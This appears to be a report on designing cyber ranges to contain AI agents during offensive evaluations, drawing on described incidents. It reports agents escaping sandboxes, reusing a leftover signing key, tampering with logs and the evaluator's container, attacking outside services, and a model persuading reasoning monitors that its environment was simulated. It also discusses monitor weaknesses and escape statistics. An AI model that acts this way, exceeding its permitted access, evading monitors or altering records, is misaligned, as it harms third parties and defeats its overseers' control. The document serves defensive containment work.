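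An agent may also be able to mislead a control system that uses AI. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic (2026) tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated. A guard that checks only the format of a message can't be persuaded in this way, so a range needs fixed rules alongside any AI monitor.

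Between events, staff have to wipe the disks thoroughly and replace every password and key the agent could have read. The wipe removes the agent's files whether or not anyone recognizes them, but the agent may not need to leave any code behind. OpenAI's agents regained administrator access with a leftover signing key. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a similar concern among participants in a NIST workshop, that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use many connected services, so responders may also have to revoke its credentials.

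People and results are one route out of the range. Staff can still release numbers in a fixed format. A transcript of the agent's work is harder to release because it includes any attack code the agent wrote and may contain instructions that another AI model would follow when reading it.

The system that records the transcript also has to be out of the agent's reach. OpenAI found that some agents had tried to erase or alter their outputs and logs, or to put malicious code in the evaluator's container. None of the log tampering it observed affected the records that its graders and monitors used.

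### Where the model runs

The model can run inside the range, or it can run outside and send its commands in over one connection.

Running the model inside the range allows complete disconnection, but the range has to hold the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, or 1 TB. If each AI processor has 140 GB of memory, the range needs eight processors to load one copy. The developer also has to trust the range with the weights, its most valuable asset. The server that holds them needs its own enclosure, because an agent that took over the server could copy the model. After a classified test, the range may have to keep or destroy the storage that held the weights.

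In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its testing partners to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default when the model runs outside the test environment. The only permitted outside connection is to the model's API, the interface through which programs send it requests. Partners should check the whole configuration before every evaluation and keep the API keys outside the sandbox. An agent that obtained a key might use it to start unmonitored copies of the model.

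A range could also put the program that calls the model outside the enclosure. This program would send each command in through a guard and receive the output as plain text, so the enclosure would have no connection to the API. The guard could limit the length of each message and reject anything that wasn't text, which would protect the machines at each end from malformed messages. It couldn't stop secrets from leaving, because the agent has to be free to write any command and the guard therefore couldn't restrict messages to a few fixed words. At 20,000 characters per step, 1,000 steps could carry 20 MB of text out of the enclosure, enough for many programs.

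An agent in a sealed enclosure could also reach the internet through the model service if the service offers web search or runs code on the provider's servers. Staff have to turn these features off and confirm that they stay off.

For an unclassified test, one inspected connection to a model outside the range is a reasonable compromise. In a classified test, the messages to the model would describe the target and the attack, so the servers running it would need approval to handle that information. Hosting the model inside the range may be easier than getting a commercial service approved.

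### Tools, targets and fresh enclosures

Before a run, range staff can install common attack tools in each enclosure, along with a read-only copy of the software library the agent is likely to need. The agent then doesn't need a package server to download software, but it may be unable to finish its task if staff leave something out.

An agent may attack the boundary if its task is impossible, and isolation can itself make a task impossible. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive links, which the agent couldn't open without the internet, so it tried to fetch them through the package server. Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable, and AISI is adding similar checks. On a range, a person could first solve the task inside the sealed enclosure, using only the agent's tools.

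The enclosure should contain no real passwords or names of real organizations. Staff can give fictional companies web addresses ending in ".example", which nobody can register on the public internet. They can also plant false passwords that trigger an alarm when an agent uses them outside its permitted area. Voluntary guidance from NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) suggests similar traps, called canaries, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

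Agents may notice that a target is artificial, but they don't judge this reliably. In one of its July incidents, Mythos 5 took the 2026 date as evidence that the real internet was staged. Anthropic now asks partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second statement may be false. In Anthropic's later experiments, adding clues that an attack was unauthorized made Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. Clear instructions take little effort to write, so they are worth giving even though some agents will disregard them.

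Each run should start in a fresh enclosure. Wiping and checking physical servers with 4 TB drives adds about 4.4 hours per run. Staff could save time by discarding only the virtual machines after each run and wiping the servers at the end of the day, but an agent that broke through the hypervisor in the morning could then leave something on the server for an agent that runs in the afternoon.

### Who can stop a run

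OpenAI has tightened its rules since June, when its on-call staff let the evaluation continue despite an alert. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This is a large improvement, but 30 minutes is a long time for an agent. At one action every ten seconds, a single agent would take another 180 actions, and 1,200 agents would take 216,000. A range should stop the run automatically and let staff investigate afterwards. When Anthropic's new classifier detects an escape attempt, for example, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

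False alarms can also trigger automatic stops. If a monitor wrongly flags one action in 10,000 and a run has 5,000 actions, it will end about 39 percent of harmless runs. Staff will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, so someone with no stake in the schedule should approve any change to its sensitivity.

The range should name a person on each shift who can stop a test without asking anyone, and require a more senior person to approve a restart. Staff should practice on a harmless script by cutting the connection and timing how long the script takes to stop. Covering one post around the clock takes five people working 40 hours a week, because a week has 168 hours.

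The table gives rough estimates of what each choice costs.

| Choice | Realism | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inside the range | Little lost | AI processors and secure storage for the weights | Installation of each new version |
| Model outside, with one inspected connection | Little lost | A guard and staff to maintain it | A short delay at each step |
| Preloaded software | The agent can't fetch a tool that nobody expected | Storage in every enclosure | A rehearsal to find missing software |
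| No shared services | Little lost, unless the test is about agents working together | A copy of each service for every run | Longer set-up |
| No real passwords or targets | The agent may notice the imitation | Engineers to build and update it | Days or weeks for a large network |
| Fresh enclosure for each run | Agents can't build on earlier work | More equipment, or fewer runs | About 4.4 hours per run on physical servers |
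| Staff and monitors that can stop a run | Some runs end early | Five people for each round-the-clock post | Drills, and repeats after false alarms |

### How much a clean record proves

In AISI's July tests, 10 of 122 runs (8.2 percent) included an unsanctioned action. If every run independently has probability *p* of such an action, the chance of at least one in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 30 runs at 8.2 percent, this is about 92 percent, so an organization that repeated AISI's set-up for a test of that size should have expected at least one unsanctioned action.

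Individual models differ widely from the average. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, and at that rate the chance of at least one such run in 30 is 99.9 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 runs, which gives a chance of about 58 percent, although a rate based on one bad run is very uncertain.

A range that completes 122 runs without an escape could still have an escape rate as high as about 2.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This limit comes from the same formula, with (1 − *p*)^122 set equal to 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a close approximation, so a range needs about 3,000 runs without an escape to show that its rate is below 1 in 1,000.

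Even an escape rate of 1 in 1,000 runs may be too high. At that rate, a range that carried out 1,000 runs a year would have a 63 percent chance of at least one escape each year.

Three thousand runs would also take a long time. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours each. At that length, 3,000 runs across 50 parallel enclosures would take about 25 to 85 days, plus about 11 days for wiping the servers between runs. The developer might release a new version before the range had finished, and staff would then have to start counting again.

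These calculations assume that runs don't affect each other and that staff notice every escape. AISI's agents reused accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left, so their runs weren't independent. Anthropic's review of about 141,000 runs missed a set of transcripts from evaluations that also had internet access. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to examine 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no further cases as severe. If staff notice only half the escapes, a range needs about 6,000 apparently clean runs to support the same claim.

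Runs are more informative when the agent tries to escape than when it has no reason to. Anthropic asks partners to have the model analyze the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then try to break out, under close supervision and without internet access. If it succeeds, the model should stop and report it. Ideally, partners put the sandbox inside a second one for this test. But even after 122 failed attempts, the upper bound on the model's success rate is 2.4 percent, and the model may not have tried its hardest.

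A modest number of clean runs therefore can't justify a weak boundary. Engineers need to be able to explain from the boundary's construction why it is safe, as they can when there is no connecting cable or when the guard is simple enough to check in full.

### The arguments over internet access

AISI argues for testing on the live internet because it shows what a model could do for a capable human attacker. If a test without the internet makes a model seem weaker than it is, the developer may release it with too few safeguards. AISI still allows internet access after the July incident, but evaluators now have to justify it each time.

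Anthropic also accepts some exceptions. If an evaluation of a pre-release model needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside the scope of the test. It has asked the field to discuss how to weigh the realism that internet access adds against the risk.

OpenAI is stricter about high-risk work and prohibits it from reaching the internet even indirectly. These workloads may use only a service that supplies stored copies of internet content, for specific purposes. DETER's designers also thought unknown malware should be isolated, though they knew this would prevent researchers from working remotely.

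Live internet access can also make the results less accurate. CAISI, the NIST center that evaluates AI models, searched its old transcripts and found models using the internet to look up walkthroughs and answers to capture-the-flag challenges. A model that finds an answer online may get a high score without being able to carry out the attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for help with an evaluation, which could have made its results inaccurate even if they had harmed nobody.

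Disconnecting the range from the internet is the better choice for measuring an agent's technical ability. Staff can supply stored copies of most of the useful parts of the internet, including software, manuals and reports of known flaws, and leave out the answers to the test. The agent may do somewhat worse than it would with live access, but staff can estimate the difference by adding more material and repeating the test.

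Live access is easier to justify when the test is meant to show whether an agent will restrain itself on the real internet. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 percent, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Their behavior therefore doesn't show what they would have done to a real company.

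Testing an offensive agent on the live internet endangers people who haven't agreed to take part. Researchers can learn a good deal by varying how strongly a simulation suggests to the agent that its targets are real, and by studying past incidents. They should try both before connecting another agent with reduced safeguards to the internet.

### Changes and guidance since the incidents

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of pre-release models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments. It acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It has since moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and had pre-release models attack its virtual machine software. A review of recent internal evaluations found no model that had broken out of Anthropic's own sandboxes, but found several configuration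 mistakes that models had used.

Anthropic also found that its new live monitors reliably detected the behavior from the incidents. The company already knew about these attacks, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitors would detect new ones. METR has an initial eight-week agreement to investigate the incidents and will have access to transcripts and staff.

OpenAI removed the package server from the affected research environment and required every workload there to use a small virtual machine. It now requires that written reasoning be monitored whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It is also developing a way to stop every evaluation of a given type at once. Much of this work was unfinished when OpenAI described it in August, and the company said the work had caused significant costs and delays.

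AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. It is also introducing monitors that can block an action during a run, and checking past evaluations for incidents it may have missed.

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular has described work on its set-up documents and on rechecking its test environments. The commentary recommends that evaluators record each run's configuration. If range operators later discover a faulty firewall setting, they can immediately list the affected runs. Without such records, they may have to search every transcript, as Anthropic did.

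The most detailed official guidance is the set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. They are meant for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, especially before release and with reduced safeguards. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order.

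The agencies recommend single-use equipment where possible and a strict list of permitted connections, all passing through a monitored gateway. They want operators to test the controls with both people and AI systems, but to use AI only where an action outside its scope couldn't harm critical systems. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a run starts or resumes. Operators should also decide beforehand what will trigger a shutdown, including the failure of a monitor or tampering with it.

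This is good advice for most AI laboratories, but the gateway could become a weak point. OpenAI's package server was also a permitted connection, meant to give agents only what they needed. The agencies recognize the general danger and tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). For the most capable agents, removing the gateway is safer than monitoring it.

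Their definition of an incident is also too narrow for a range. It covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to take. If a malicious file on a target tells the agent to attack another network, the agent is following an adversary's instruction, so the attack may not count as an incident. A range should stop the run whether or not an adversary prompted the attack.

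The guidance doesn't replace the rules for classified systems, although the NSA's involvement makes it relevant to military ranges. The Test Resource Management Center gives no separate rules for AI agents in its public description of the National Cyber Range Complex.

### Three levels of containment

No public standard matches containment to an agent's ability. The three levels below are an inference from the practices and incidents described so far, and no authority has adopted them.

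| Level | Agents | Boundary | Model | Between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use only known attacks in testing, and have the developer's safeguards on | Virtual machines, with a short list of permitted connections through a monitored gateway | Outside, through its API | New virtual machines and passwords |
| 2 | Use only known attacks in testing, but have safeguards reduced or off | No internet, separate physical servers for each run, and a guard on the command channel | Outside, through one inspected connection | Wiped servers and new keys |
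| 3 | Have found and used unknown flaws, or nobody has tested whether they can | No physical connection to the outside, and no shared equipment with other tests during the run | Inside | Restored firmware, or hardware reserved for the same program |

All three levels need automatic stopping, records the agent can't reach, and a named person in charge. At level 3, that person should be in the building and have a switch that cuts the power or the network without depending on the control system. An agent that handles a classified attack tool also belongs at level 3, however capable the agent is, because a leak could expose the tool.

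Safeguards can move an agent from level 2 to level 1, but not out of level 3, because they make it less likely to attack but don't remove its ability to do so. Good behavior in one run is weak evidence that an agent will behave well in another. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack in one run, but when researchers restarted it from earlier points in that run, it usually continued the attack.

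A new model should start at level 3 and move down only after testers have tried hard to get it to find unknown flaws and escape. Its predecessor's record isn't enough, since AISI had judged internet access acceptable based on earlier models. If an agent at level 1 or 2 finds an unknown flaw in the range's own software, staff should stop the test and move it to level 3.

Under this scheme, OpenAI's research model belonged at level 3 as soon as it exploited an unknown flaw in the package server in June. Many other leading models would also start at level 3, because the models tested in *AgentCyberRange* found vulnerabilities that weren't part of the benchmark.

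Level 3 will be too expensive for many evaluators, mainly because they need the model's weights and the hardware to run it. A developer already has both, so it could build the sealed environment and let government testers work there. The testers would then depend on the developer's equipment, so they should check the isolation themselves.

A military range may be closer to level 3 than most civilian evaluators are. It already has secure rooms, experience keeping events separate, and a routine for cleaning equipment. It would still need hardware to run the model, automatic monitors for the agent, and a way to give each run its own enclosure instead of reusing one for a whole event. Its authorizing official would also have to approve a test in which the agent may look for flaws in the range itself.
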